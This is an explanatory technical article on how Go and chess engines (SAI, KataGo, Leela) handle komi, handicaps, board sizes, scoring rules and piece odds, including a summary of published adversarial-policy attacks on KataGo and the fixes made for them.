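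SAI has two settings, λ and μ, that control how many points it adds or subtracts when it evaluates a position. If both are 0, it plays for the real result. If both are 1, it adds or subtracts enough points to make the current position even. For settings in between, it averages the win probability over a range of komi values. This is effectively dynamic komi with a value output that can respond to the changes in komi.

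Each self-play game gives only one result at one komi, which is little information for fitting a whole curve. Morandin and colleagues therefore varied the komi between games. They also branched new games from positions in earlier ones, resetting the komi so that both sides had an equal chance of winning by the network's estimate. In their previous work on a 7×7 board, they could not get good estimates of both parameters without branching.

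SAI's network input contains neither the komi nor the color to move, so α, β and the policy are the same at every komi. If SAI played the move with the highest policy probability, it would play the same move at komi 6.5 and 7.5. Without a tree search, it could adjust to the komi only by using the curve to score each legal move once.

With search, SAI chose different moves in the same position at two komi values. It played two games as White against Oh Chimin, a 7-dan amateur of roughly professional strength, at komi 3.5 and 1.5. The first 15 moves were identical, but on move 16 SAI played D2 in the first game and B4 in the second. Morandin and colleagues take this as confirmation that SAI's evaluations depend on the komi. However, this is only one pair of games, and multithreaded searches can differ by chance.

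### What SAI gained and lost

Morandin and colleagues tested SAI with a komi handicap by having three strong networks play against themselves and three weaker networks, with 1,000 visits per move. With a 4-point penalty, the strong network plays at komi 3.5 as White and 11.5 as Black. The table shows the strong networks' average win rate across both colors.

| Penalty | Against itself | Against the strongest of the weaker networks | Against the middle one | Against the weakest |
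|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.0% | 72.0% | 81.3% | 97.0% |
| 2 | 22.8% | 52.5% | 84.0% | 93.8% |
| 4 | 14.7% | 23.6% | 73.8% | 83.9% |
| 6 | 6.2% | 8.3% | 50.6% | 64.4% |
| 8 | 2.3% | 2.1% | 5.6% | 16.4% |

Six points is a lot on such a small board, and the weakest opponent was still better than a strong amateur. But a stronger player wins some games from behind anyway, and no network with a fixed komi played the same matches, so the table can't show how many of SAI's wins were due to the curve.

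The test of severe handicaps is more informative because it changes only the setting. The three strong networks played White at komi 6.5 against the weakest network, which started with two extra stones. Two of the three won less than 5% of these games when they played for the real result. With λ at 0.5, they won 12.0% and 22.5%. So desperate play did lose them games, at least in this situation. But the third network did not improve, raising λ to 1 gave no further gain, and the effect was inconsistent at the three less extreme handicaps.

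For a player who is ahead, imaginary points raise the margin, sometimes at the cost of wins. These are the averages for the strong networks as White against the weakest opponent:

| Setting | Games won | Average winning margin |
|---|---|---|
| Real result only (λ = μ = 0) | 97.2% | 7.5 |
| λ = 0.5, μ = 0 | 96.8% | 12.3 |
| λ = 1, μ = 0 | 96.5% | 16.6 |
| λ = 1, μ = 0.5 | 85.2% | 28.9 |
| λ = 1, μ = 0.5, only when the win probability exceeds 50% | 90.7% | 36.2 |
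| λ = μ = 1 | 80.8% | 31.2 |

Against this opponent, SAI could more than double its margin with almost no drop in its win rate. But when the strong networks played Black against themselves, setting λ = 1 and μ = 0 reduced their share of wins from 30.0% to 11.5%. Using this setting only when the win probability exceeded 50% brought the share back to 29.3%. Aiming for points is therefore safest for a player who is already ahead.

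SAI also won four of its five games against Oh. It won as White with penalties of 0, 2 and 4 points, lost with a penalty of 6, and then won as Black with the same penalty.

### KataGo's komi input and score term

KataGo's network takes the komi as an input. Wu divides it by 15 and sets its sign by the player to move, so a komi of 7.5 becomes +0.5 when White is to move and −0.5 when Black is. The network combines this number with its other general inputs and adds the result to its activations at every point of the board, right after the first layer. The policy, unlike SAI's, can therefore depend on the komi, and so can the value.

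An input helps a network only if it varies in training. In KataGo's self-play, the komi is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 7 and standard deviation 1, then rounded to a whole or half point. In 5% of games the standard deviation is 10, so just under 4% of games have a komi below 4 or above 10. Another 5% of games give Black extra moves at the start, up to three on a full-size board. KataGo adjusts the komi to make nine out of ten of these games fair, so only about one game in 200 is a handicap game that leaves White at a disadvantage. None of them comes close to the largest traditional handicap, which is nine stones.

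KataGo also predicts the final score and includes it in the value that its search maximizes. The value of a finished game is +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, plus

c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀) / B)

where x is the final margin, x₀ the margin that the network expects at the start of the search, and B the width of the board. Wu lowered the weight c from 0.5 to 0.4 and then 0.3 during training, and used 0.25 in test matches. For unfinished positions, KataGo averages the term over the range of scores that the network considers likely.

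With c = 0.3 on a 19×19 board, one certain extra point adds 0.010 to the utility. Going from a loss to a win adds 2, so the point is worth half a percentage point of win probability. Ten extra points are worth 4.6 percentage points. Twenty are worth less than twice as much as ten because the arctangent flattens, which discourages gambling on huge gains. Centering the term on x₀ keeps it steep around that score. If it were centered on zero instead, one more point at a lead of 40 would count for less than a fifth as much as at a level score.

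The score term penalizes slack moves during training as well as in play. It affects the raw policy because the policy learns from the search's visits. Wu expected the term to give the policy clearer targets in decided games, since a move that gains points would usually be good in a close game too. In a comparison run without it, the search spread its visits over more moves, and KataGo learned more slowly. These runs reached only expert amateur level, so they don't show how much the term matters for the strongest networks.

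The term also changes the objective slightly. KataGo can prefer a move with a somewhat lower chance of winning if it expects a much larger margin. That choice is a mistake if only winning matters, though c keeps the mistake small.

KataGo still makes endgame mistakes even though it counts points. Husna (2024), in *Analysing KataGo*, matched it against an exact solver, a program that calculates the true result of a position, and reports a success rate of 90.8%. If success means winning from a position that is theoretically won, the other 9.2% are errors under any objective. Husna also found that networks with stronger policies chose better moves.

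Wu's own tests provide little evidence about play at unusual komi. During training, each new network had to win at least half of 200 games against the current one, and all of these games used a komi of 7.5. The matches that compared training methods also used this komi.

### Telling the network who is stronger

Komi and score prediction don't account for the opponent being weaker in a handicap game. KataGo gained an input for this in 2020, which Wu, posting as lightvector, described that January in the forum thread *KataGo new run*. In a small share of self-play games, one side searches up to eight times as much as the other but starts at a disadvantage, either from handicap stones or from a large komi in the opponent's favor. The input marks which side searches more.

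The side with more search wins more often than you would expect from the position alone, especially when the position is complicated. Its policy therefore learns to complicate the game, and the other side's policy learns to simplify it. Because both sides use the same network, the side with less search learns to avoid any trick that works too well, and the trick soon stops working.

In an actual handicap game, both colors get the normal amount of search. The program only switches the input depending on whose move it is considering. For White, it then looks for moves that lead to positions in which a stronger player would beat a weaker one, instead of positions that are good between equals. For the same reason, lightvector expects the program to suggest solid moves for Black, which may give up a few points to avoid a fight.

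Earlier KataGo networks, like other programs trained by self-play, began high-handicap games by invading all four corners at the 3-3 points, which are on the third line from both nearby edges. The new network stopped doing this, although it still tended to play the 3-3 invasion in even games. Wu tentatively suggests that the invasion settles the corners too quickly and makes the game too easy for Black.

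If he is right, the old invasion is a good candidate for an outdated move. It is a sound way to take territory between equal players, but for a player far behind against a weaker opponent, it may remove the complications that offer the best chance of a comeback. The evidence is a handful of online games, and no one has published how much, if at all, the invasion lowers White's winning chances. A tester could measure this by fixing White's first moves in a set of handicap games, with and without the invasions, and having the same network finish them against a weaker one.

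KataGo's release notes for version 1.3 list handicap play among the new features of this training run. The setting that controls it is called the playout doubling advantage (PDA) because each unit represents a doubling of the search. A positive value makes KataGo play as the stronger side, and a negative value makes it play as the weaker side. According to the release notes, a later version reduced distortions on small boards and made the setting negative by default when KataGo receives handicap stones. Users can also set it manually for other unbalanced openings.

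A manual setting matters because a handicap doesn't always appear as stones on the board. In *KataGo: How many stones?* (2020), a user suggests starting with an empty board and giving Black 25.5 points instead of five handicap stones. A program that chose its style only by counting handicap stones would treat this as a game between equals. The komi input would indicate that White is far behind, but not that White is the stronger player.

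### Newer networks and human-style models

The networks have become much stronger since then. KataGo's training site announced a large new network on 8 April 2026 and describes it as very strong. By August 2026, the Go study program KaTrain was distributing KataGo 1.18.1. The training site claims only that KataGo plays handicap games "reasonably". No win rates by number of handicap stones appear to have been published for the 2025 and 2026 networks.

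In 2026 Shin Jin-seo, one of the world's best professionals, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap. Three games are too few to reveal a weakness in KataGo's handicap style, and two stones may be close to the gap between KataGo and the best humans even when KataGo plays handicap games well. Larger handicaps against amateurs would test the style better, because KataGo, playing White, would depend on its opponent's mistakes from the first move.

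The PDA setting is limited in such games because it is trained against a version of KataGo with less search. That version is still far stronger than most people and has none of their typical misconceptions. Since version 1.15, KataGo has also had a separate model trained on human games. The notes for version 1.15.3 include an example configuration that combines this model with search for very strong, "possibly mildly-superhuman" play that keeps some human style.

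That configuration imitates a strong human, which is a different goal from beating a weak one. A handicap program could instead use the human model to predict Black's replies and the ordinary network to judge the resulting positions. White could then choose moves that players of a given rank often answer badly. No published test seems to show whether this wins more handicap games than the PDA setting.

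### Does the raw policy respond to komi?

KataGo's policy can respond to the komi without search, but there appears to be no published measurement of how much it does. Its training gives reason to expect a response, but a weak one. The searches that produced its training targets used the correct komi, so the targets should change with the komi in positions where it determines whether safe or risky play is better. In most positions, though, the best move for points is also the best move for winning, and the score term strengthens that overlap, so a policy that ignored small changes in komi would often still play well.

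A test would take little computing time, because the networks are public and each answer needs only one evaluation. The tester would collect endgame positions in which Black can safely finish 7 points ahead before komi or take a risk to gain more, and run the policy on each at komi 6.5 and 7.5. A deep search at each komi would confirm that the right move changes. If the policy ranks the same move first at both values, it receives komi as an input but doesn't adjust its choice to it.

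Komi also provides a control. Wu notes that usually only every second point of komi matters, because the final margin is odd when the players own every point of a board with an odd number of points. Moving the komi from 5.5 to 6.5 therefore rarely changes the winner, while moving it from 6.5 to 7.5 does if Black leads by 7 before komi. A policy that tracks the winning condition should change its preferences much more in the second case. If it shifts equally in both, it is probably responding to the size of the komi rather than to who wins.

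## Board size and scoring rules in Go networks

Go players use different board sizes, scoring rules and komi. According to Wu, almost all the major programs modelled on AlphaZero supported only one board size and one set of rules when KataGo appeared. KataGo trains a single network on many combinations of board size and rules.

### Fitting several boards into one network

AlphaGo Zero's main layers would work on a board of any size, but its output layers would not. The last layer of the policy takes two numbers for each point of the 19×19 board, 722 in all, and produces 362 outputs, one for each point and one for passing. It has a separate weight for every pair of input and output. A 13×13 board would supply 338 numbers and need 170 outputs, so the trained weights would not fit.

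If a program placed a smaller board in a corner of the 19×19 grid, an ordinary network would treat the unused points as playable. KataGo masks the unused points by marking the points on the board in one input channel and setting the network's activations to zero everywhere else. Its policy applies the same weights at every point, so no weight is specific to one board size.

The network also needs to know how large the board is, because the same average can stand for very different totals. If a feature averages 0.1 per point, it adds up to 8.1 on a 9×9 board and 36.1 on a 19×19 board. In the first version of KataGo, some layers therefore computed three numbers for each channel: its maximum over the board, its mean, and its mean multiplied by

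(B − 14) / 10

where B is the width of the board. The multiplier is −0.5 on 9×9, 0 on 14×14 and 0.5 on 19×19. The network broadcasts the results back to every point, so a local decision can depend on the size of the board. For its score predictions, it also uses a mean scaled by the square of the width, since the number of points grows that way.

### Strength from 7×7 to 19×19, and beyond

KataGo now trains on every square board from 7×7 to 19×19. By default, 35% of training games use 19×19, 10% use 13×13, 4% use 9×9, and 1% each use 7×7 and 8×8.

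Wu, posting as lightvector in *AI opinions on "fairest" komi by board size*, thinks that boards of 13×13 and larger share at least 95% of the relevant knowledge. He bases this on how much one point of komi changes the win rate. Under Japanese rules, raising the komi from 5.5 to 6.5 lowers Black's win rate by 7 percentage points on 19×19, 14 on 13×13, 22 on 11×11 and 44 on 9×9. If KataGo played much worse on the smaller boards, its mistakes would outweigh a single point, and the effect there would be smaller than this smooth trend predicts. The argument is reasonable but indirect. The win rates come from games KataGo played against itself, so they wouldn't reveal a weakness that both sides share.

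KataGo's developers fine-tuned a network on 9×9 alone for about three months, using a few home graphics cards. KataGo's page of opening books describes the result as far stronger on 9×9 than the normal networks. Training on many sizes may also weaken play on 19×19, because a network has limited capacity. Wu suggests separate training runs for the most important sizes to get maximum strength.

No one appears to have published a measurement of KataGo's strength on boards larger than 19×19. Masking and shared weights let the network process a larger grid, but on 25×25 the multiplier in the formula above would be 1.1, more than twice its highest value in training. Local fighting skills would probably carry over better than judgments about the whole board. The Hex networks of Soemers and colleagues did well on larger boards, but partly because their opponents there had trained less.

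### Fair komi and the opening

Fair komi is the komi at which both players have an equal chance. Lightvector estimated it for each board size with long searches by one KataGo network. This selection also shows how often Black wins at a komi of 7.5:

| Board | Fair komi, Japanese rules | Fair komi, Chinese rules | Black's win rate at 7.5, Japanese rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 8 | 9 | 99% |
| 8×8 | 9 | 10 | 90% |
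| 9×9 | 6 | 7 | 13% |
| 11×11 | 6 | 5.5–6.5 | 22% |
| 13×13 | 6 | 7 | 31% |
| 15×15 | 6.5 | 7 | 37% |
| 19×19 | 6.5 | 7 | 42% |

A komi of 7.5 is far too small on an 8×8 board and far too large on a 9×9 board, so a value network that ignored board size would be badly wrong on at least one of them. Fair komi varies even more on smaller boards. Under Japanese rules, its probable values are 0 on 4×4, 24 on 5×5 and 3 on 6×6.

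These values are one program's estimates, and some are more certain than others. KataGo's later opening books use the same values for 7×7, 8×8 and 9×9. lightvector was confident that the fair komi on 8×8 isn't higher than his estimate, but less sure that it isn't lower, because White has risky tactics that might work.

The best first move also changes with board size. On the smallest boards with an odd width, the centre point is especially strong for Black. Boards with an even width have no single centre point, which may explain why Black's advantage is smaller on 4×4 and 6×6 than on the neighbouring odd sizes. On 9×9, openings nearer the corners are about as good as the centre, and on larger boards they are better. A policy trained only on 19×19 could therefore open near a corner on 7×7, where the centre is much better.

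Board size also determines which komi changes affect who wins. Under Chinese rules on 19×19, Black's win rate stays at 55–56% when the komi rises from 5.5 to 6.5, then drops to 41% at 7.5. On 18×18 it drops from 65% to 48% with the first increase and barely changes with the second. KataGo's evaluation therefore reflects which komi changes affect the winner, but it does so with the aid of an extra input that combines komi and board size. Wu added this input because he considered the alternation between odd and even boards extremely hard for a network to learn. The win rates also come from searches, so they don't show whether the policy's preferred move changes.

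### Area and territory

Chinese rules use area scoring, which counts a player's stones on the board plus the empty points they surround. Japanese rules use territory scoring, which counts the surrounded empty points plus prisoners. Prisoners are the stones a player captured during the game and the opponent's dead stones left on the board at the end. A stone is dead if its owner could not have saved it from capture.

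Suppose all the borders on a 7×7 board are settled. Black has 14 stones and surrounds 12 empty points, while White has 13 stones and surrounds 10. There are no prisoners, and the komi is 1.5. White passes, and Black plays an unnecessary stone inside its own territory.

| | Area scoring | Territory scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Black's count before the extra stone | 14 + 12 = 26 | 12 |
| White's count, with komi | 13 + 10 + 1.5 = 24.5 | 10 + 1.5 = 11.5 |
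| Result if Black passes | Black wins by 1.5 | Black wins by 0.5 |
| Black's count after the extra stone | 15 + 11 = 26 | 11 |
| Result after the extra stone | Black wins by 1.5 | White wins by 0.5 |

Under area scoring, Black's stone inside Black's own territory fills a point that already counted for Black, so the score doesn't change. Under territory scoring, Black loses that point and therefore the game. If Black had instead been answering a White stone that could not survive there, the territory score would not have changed, because Black would have lost one empty point and gained one prisoner.

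Under area scoring, when no other points are left to play for, a player can reinforce a position without losing points, even if it is probably safe already. A search-free policy trained only under area scoring could plausibly learn to do this routinely, and would then lose points under territory scoring.

Whole-game results are too coarse to detect such a habit. *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014) trained networks to predict human moves and tested them against GNU Go, an older conventional program. One network won 86% of its games under Chinese rules and 85% under Japanese rules, and another won 87% and 91%. Most good moves are good under both sets of rules, and a wasted point changes the result only in a close game.

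Territory scoring also distinguishes more finely between moves than area scoring does. Under area scoring, the final margin usually changes in steps of two points, so more moves tie for best. KataGo's opening books for 8×8 contain far fewer optimal lines under Japanese rules, which use territory scoring, than under area scoring.

### Rule settings and the cleanup phases

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, describe the settings that KataGo varies in training and gives to its network as inputs. Besides komi, they are:

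- **Scoring:** area or territory.
- **Ko:** how the rules prevent endless cycles of captures. The simple rule forbids immediately recapturing to restore the previous position, while stricter versions forbid repeating any earlier position.
- **Suicide:** whether a player may make a move that removes their own stones.
- **Tax:** whether certain surrounded points don't count, such as those in a seki, a standoff in which neither player can safely attack.
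- **Button:** whether the first player to pass gets half a point, which gives area scoring some of the finer distinctions of territory scoring.

Japanese rules are hard to automate because players normally agree on which stones are dead, while a program that plays itself needs a mechanical procedure. Under territory scoring, KataGo's rules therefore continue the game for two cleanup phases after both sides pass.

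The first phase changes only the ko rules. The change is meant to prevent a threat elsewhere on the board from saving a group that is dead on its own, in line with Japanese rules. The second phase also gives a player one point for each move. If Black needs three moves inside Black's own territory to capture a dead stone, Black loses three points of territory but gains three points for the moves. The players can therefore play on to settle which stones are dead without losing points.

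The two changes come in separate phases so that players don't compete over who passes first. The new ko rules can make a defensive move necessary. If moves also earned a point from the start of cleanup, a player would want to make that defence as the first cleanup move. Both sides might then waste moves trying to get the first turn, an incentive that doesn't exist under Japanese rules.

KataGo's "territory" setting matches Japanese rules closely but not perfectly. Around the start of 2021, KataGo's developers corrected a mistake in positions known as double ko death, where Japanese rules treat a group as dead although it takes part in two kos. According to the documentation, networks trained before or shortly after the correction may still misjudge these positions, even in an updated program. The setting in the network's input is still "territory", but its exact meaning has changed, so an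 old network might spend a move on stones that no longer need one.

### Passing with dead stones on the board

Tromp-Taylor rules, a form of area scoring widely used by computer programs, have no procedure for agreeing on dead stones. An empty region counts for a player only if it touches no enemy stones, so one dead stone left on the board can cancel a large territory. KataGo's training used a slightly more lenient version that removes enemy stones from pass-alive territory, where the surrounding stones would survive even if the opponent could make any number of moves in a row.

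Wang and colleagues trained a network to beat a fixed KataGo network under these rules. Without search, that KataGo network plays at about the level of a weak professional. The attacker, which searched 600 positions per move, won 1,047 of 1,048 games against it but loses to human amateurs.

FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go* explains how its attacker beats KataGo. The attacker takes a small area in one corner and scatters weak stones across the rest of the board. KataGo surrounds these stones and could easily capture most of them, but it passes before doing so. The attacker then passes too, which ends the game. Because the weak stones are still on the board, most of KataGo's territory does not count, and the attacker wins with the points from its corner.

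KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games and won the other three. After its last move, its value network gave it a winning chance of more than 99.5% in every game and predicted an average lead of 134.5 points. If both players had then passed, KataGo would have lost by an average of 86 points. The attacker's network predicted the results almost exactly, so this type of network can learn to evaluate such positions.

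The attack doesn't seem to depend on a precise arrangement of stones. Playing without search, a network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training lost every game to a program that played random legal moves. When the stronger network played Black, it lost 45% of its games to a program that played random moves near the edge. These simple programs won mostly because of the komi, whereas the trained attacker often won by more than 50 points with either color.

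### A rules technicality or a mistake?

In the forum thread *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, several readers objected that the attack exploits a technicality, because human players would agree that the scattered stones are dead and KataGo would win. One reader argued that KataGo deserved credit for playing the way people want it to.

One of the researchers replied that they had used rules that KataGo had trained on and that the network received as input. Wang and colleagues add that they had switched off the optional features that make KataGo pass earlier against people. This answers the claim that KataGo was set up for a different game, but it doesn't show that the network had much opportunity to learn the right move. Another reader pointed out that self-play may rarely produce large territories full of scattered dead stones. KataGo's developer estimated that games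 under these rules made up a few percent of the training data, or 10% to 20% counting rules that differ only in details such as ko and self-capture. No one has reported how many of those games contained similar positions.

The pass was therefore not a configuration mismatch in these matches. There would be a mismatch if someone wanted games scored by human custom, under which the pass is correct, but judged them by Tromp-Taylor rules.

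KataGo's early pass looks like an outdated move under the rules in use, but the cause is an unfamiliar position rather than a new rule. In self-play, passing when far ahead is normally safe because the lead is secure, but here the lead is not secure. The errors are also concentrated on passing. When Wang and colleagues prevented KataGo from passing too early, it won all 1,600 test games against the same attacker. If the position had confused KataGo more generally, it would have made other losing mistakes too.

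The policy wrongly favored passing, and the value network also misjudged the score by more than 200 points. This may be because KataGo also trains under territory scoring, where passing with dead stones on the board is correct because cleanup phases follow. The network may carry that judgment over to area scoring in positions it has rarely encountered. A tester could check this by switching only the scoring input. If the policy passes just as readily under both settings, it isn't using the scoring rule in positions where the rule determines whether passing is correct.

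### Repairs

A little search almost eliminates the mistake. Against KataGo with 8 visits per move, the attacker won only 15% of its games, and from 32 visits it could no longer exploit KataGo. An improved attacker that modelled KataGo's search won 88% of its games at 8 visits but only 8% at 16. Search works here because two passes end the game, so looking two moves ahead is enough to find the true result. In misère Hex, the end of the game was usually too far away for search to reach.

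A search-free policy needs another solution, such as Wang and colleagues' filter, which lets KataGo pass only if it has no legal moves outside its own pass-alive territory. The filter stops the attack but causes a new mistake in a seki, where passing can be the only safe choice. In one example, unfiltered KataGo passes and wins by 8.5 points, while filtered KataGo has to play into the seki, loses its stones there and loses the game by 25.5 points. In ordinary games without search, the filtered version won 456 of 1,000 against the unfiltered one, so the filter may also make KataGo slightly weaker in general.

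Wang and colleagues trained a second attacker that captures large ring-shaped groups and beat KataGo in 72% of games, even when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. KataGo's best-known later change addresses this weakness. Since December 2022, about 0.1% of its self-play games have started from positions where the attack is under way. FAR AI considers this attack much harder to defend against than the passing attack, because a retrained attacker could beat the updated networks.

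According to a participant in the forum thread, KataGo's developer was not worried about the passing attack because it arises only in artificial positions and search fixes it. That is reasonable for the full program, but the policy alone might benefit from a similar change to training, in which some self-play games start from positions full of dead stones under each scoring rule. These games would give the network examples in which the scoring rule determines whether it should pass.

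## Giving piece odds with an ordinary Leela network

Chess players can even out a game between unequal opponents with piece odds, in which the stronger player starts without a knight, a rook or the queen. Ordinary Leela networks learned from games between equally strong sides that nearly always began with equal material. Unlike KataGo's network, Leela's has no input for which side is stronger, so at piece odds it estimates its chances against another Leela that is a piece ahead, although the real opponent is a much weaker human.

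### When almost every move loses

A simple model links the probabilities of winning and losing, W and L, to an evaluation μ:

W = 1 / (1 + exp((1 − μ) / s))

L = 1 / (1 + exp((1 + μ) / s))

The rest is the probability of a draw. The number s measures sharpness and is high when both sides still have real chances to win. This model is a rewritten form of the one Ajedrecista discusses with another forum user in *WDL contempt of Lc0 is inversely proportional to (drawelo)^2*. At μ = 1 the chance of winning is 50%, and Leela Chess Zero adopted the same convention for displayed evaluations in 2023. On that scale, removing one of White's central pawns from the starting position lowers White's evaluation by about one unit.

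Suppose a missing knight lowers the evaluation by three units and a missing queen by nine, and s is 0.69, which corresponds to a 62% draw rate in a level position. Choosing a move that is better by a tenth of a unit then raises the expected score by 2.2 percentage points in a level position, 0.4 points with a knight missing, and less than 0.0001 points with a queen missing. A search can hardly detect the last difference, so the policy's usual move probabilities determine the choice, as they do among equally valued winning moves.

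Those preferences include piece exchanges. An even exchange does no harm in a level game, but a side that is a knight down loses pieces it needs to set problems for its opponent, and the extra knight counts for more on an emptier board. In a level position that ChessEngineLab uses as an example in *Evaluating Sharpness using LC0's WDL*, removing the queens and rooks lowered s² from 0.31 to 0.16.

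### Missing bishops

Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (December 2024) describes the developers' early tests of ordinary networks. Play got worse quickly as more pieces were removed. Missing bishops caused the most trouble, because the network "seemed to hallucinate them back into existence" and neglected the pawn weaknesses that their absence creates. In July 2023, the developers had already reported reasonable play with up to a rook and a knight missing, but poor play without bishops.

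This could be a case of outdated moves. When White advances a pawn from g2 to g3, the pawn stops guarding f3 and h3. Normally the light-squared bishop then moves to g2 and guards those squares instead. If the network still favors the pawn move when that bishop is missing, it is favoring a move that has lost part of its justification.

The developers published no positions or error counts, so their remark doesn't establish this. A matched-pair test would need several precautions:

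- **Level material.** If White is simply a bishop down, nearly every move loses and the measured cost of a bad one is close to zero. The tester could remove a black knight as well.
- **A control with the other bishop missing.** Without the dark-squared bishop, the pawn move to g3 still has its usual purpose. A deep search should confirm that the move is good in the control and bad in the test position.
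- **A clean history.** If the tester reaches the position by letting Black capture the bishop, the earlier positions in Leela's input still contain it. Leela can fill in an artificial history for a position set up by hand, and the tester should use the same method for both halves of a pair.
- **Separate tests of policy and value.** Leela has had options for both since version 0.31.

If the network chose g3 as often without the light-squared bishop as in the control, that would support the developers' description.

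Bishop odds may also be harder for any player. The developers value a pair of bishops at 7 points and two knights at 6, with each point worth roughly 70 Elo. Giving up the bishops should therefore be a handicap about 70 Elo larger, even if the network plays equally well with either. A side with only one bishop also has a lasting weakness on squares of one colour, which is why the developers later excluded single-bishop odds from their main list of handicaps.

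### Contempt

The first fix did not change the network. Chess Programming Wiki's *Contempt Factor* explains that in older programs, contempt meant giving draws a lower value against weaker opponents. Leela gained an adjustable draw score in 2020, but it had little effect on the openings Leela chose. The contempt feature added in Lc0 0.30 in 2023 adjusts the network's win, draw and loss probabilities before the search uses them.

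The change depends on sharpness, which follows from the network's probabilities:

s = 2 / (ln(1/W − 1) + ln(1/L − 1))

ChessEngineLab reports that a Leela developer gave the square of this expression as the term used for contempt. A simplified version of the adjustment is

μ′ = μ + c × s²

where c grows with the assumed rating advantage. Putting μ′ into the two earlier formulas gives the new probabilities. This leaves out the adjustment for the players' general accuracy and the limits that Leela places on extreme values.

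The user controls the adjustment through a few settings:

- Contempt is the assumed rating advantage over the opponent. WDLContemptAttenuation scales it, so Sadler, in *setting up wdl contempt for leela in nibbler*, found that his 400 points at an attenuation of 0.5 meant 200.
- WDLCalibrationElo is the assumed rating of the stronger side and determines how accurately both sides should play. The same contempt has less effect at a higher rating.
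- WDLDrawRateReference is the draw rate that the network predicts for the normal starting position. It ranges from about 0.43 to 0.65 depending on the network.
- ContemptMode determines which side has the advantage.

None of these settings makes the search play like a weaker player. Leela Chess Zero's *GM Matthew Sadler on WDL contempt* (2024) warns that the search still finds tactics well beyond the assumed level.

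### A trade against a complication

Suppose Leela is a knight down and can either trade queens or keep them on in a messy position. The network's probabilities below are invented, and c is 1.

| | Win | Draw | Loss | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade, before contempt | 1.0% | 29.0% | 70.0% | 15.5% |
| Complication, before contempt | 6.0% | 14.0% | 80.0% | 13.0% |
| Trade, after contempt | 1.7% | 40.5% | 57.8% | 22.0% |
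| Complication, after contempt | 21.6% | 30.3% | 48.0% | 36.8% |

Against an equal opponent, the trade is better by 2.5 points. But s² is 0.28 after the trade and 2.15 in the complication, so contempt raises the complication's evaluation nearly eight times as much as the trade's, which makes the complication better by almost 15 points.

An effect of this size is plausible in real positions. ChessEngineLab compares two positions that Stockfish rates at about −0.5. In one, White is down a piece and three pawns but Black has serious trouble developing, and s² is 1.8. In the other, s² is 0.14.

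The adjustment assumes that a weaker player makes mistakes most often in positions where the result between equal players is least certain. That is reasonable on average, but a particular opponent may be good at tactics and poor at quiet endings.

### From knight odds to queen odds

Between 2020 and 2022, four grandmasters won knight-odds matches against versions of an earlier engine, Komodo, by scores from 4–2 to 5–1. Each player had 15 minutes plus 10 seconds per move.

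Leela Chess Zero's *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess* describes a Leela bot that started in November 2023 with an ordinary network from the T81 training run. The bot's settings assumed a 3300-rated Leela against a 2800-rated opponent. The developers first estimated its strength at about 2600 in games of five minutes plus three seconds per move.

Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* raised the estimate after the bot had played more than 1,800 games. At knight odds, the bot performed at about 3000 on Lichess in blitz, equivalent to an international (FIDE) rating of 2700. In bullet, it won 178 games, drew 2 and lost none against opponents rated 2560 on average. Fast games favour Leela because extra time helps the weaker player more.

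By the end of February 2024 there were bots for larger handicaps too. The developers' estimates for rapid chess, in Lichess ratings, were:

| Handicap | Estimated performance |
|---|---|
| Knight | 2800 |
| Rook, Leela playing White | 2650 |
| Rook, Leela playing Black | 2500 |
| Queen, with the opponent missing a knight | 2250 |
| Queen | 1800 |

The knight bot had moved to network 816730 by then, while a smaller distilled network, t1-512x15x8h, played well without a rook, without two knights, and without a rook and a knight. The developers later explained that only some networks were good enough, and only from selected starting positions. The ratings therefore apply only to the combinations of network and starting position that worked.

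They also don't measure what contempt contributed, because the developers changed the networks and settings along the way. No one appears to have published an odds match between the same network with contempt on and off.

### David Navara's 7–3 win

On 30 March 2024 the knight bot played ten games against David Navara, then among the world's top 25 in rapid chess. Naphthalin (2024) announced in *Leela vs GM David Navara* that Leela would use the BT4 network on four powerful graphics cards, with provisional settings of 200 for contempt and 3200 for the calibration rating. The contempt of 200 isn't directly comparable with the 500 used in November, because version 0.31 fixed a bug and changed the rating model behind the setting.

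lkaufman (2024), in *Navara vs Leela Knight Odds Match*, counted 19 wins, 3 draws and 2 losses in the bot's recent games against players rated above 2500 at the match's initial time control. That is a performance rating of 2956. Navara's blitz rating was 2876, so the Elo formula would give Navara an expected score of about 39%.

Navara scored 70%, with six wins, two draws and two losses. He shortened the time control during the match, first to three minutes plus two seconds per move and later to three plus one. Sadler (2024) describes in *GM David Navara* how Navara had played through more than 250 of the bot's games by hand. His rules included keeping his king safe, exchanging queens when possible and keeping the position quiet, so he was aiming for the positions that contempt is meant to avoid.

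Both of Leela's wins came after Navara had reduced his time. In the fourth game he failed to simplify and ran short of time in a position that was still winning. In the seventh he lost on time, though his position had become worse by then. Ten games are too few to measure the bot's strength precisely, but they show that a well-prepared grandmaster could often force the simplifications that weaker opponents let it avoid.

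The bot's exchanges weren't always mistakes. Against a player rated 2354, it traded its dark-squared bishop and then used its pawns to restrict Black's remaining pieces. Sadler notes that the bot often exchanges pieces to make the opponent's position less active. A tester who counted every exchange at odds as an outdated move would misclassify such games.

### Why contempt was only a partial repair

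Contempt does not change the policy, so it has no effect when Leela plays the policy's top move without search. With search, the policy still directs the early visits towards its usual moves, so the developers recommend searching at least 10,000 positions per move. With fewer, Leela may follow its normal opening lines, even if those lines depend on the missing piece.

The value estimate is also only as good as the network's probabilities. Contempt converts two positions with the same W, D and L in the same way, even if one has weak squares that a missing bishop would normally guard. If the probabilities don't reflect that weakness, contempt can't correct them.

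The developers found that the best contempt settings for larger handicaps were close to those for knight odds. They concluded that, whatever the size of the handicap, contempt was mainly useful for allowing a reasonable opening and avoiding forced exchanges. It does not teach the network how to play without particular pieces.

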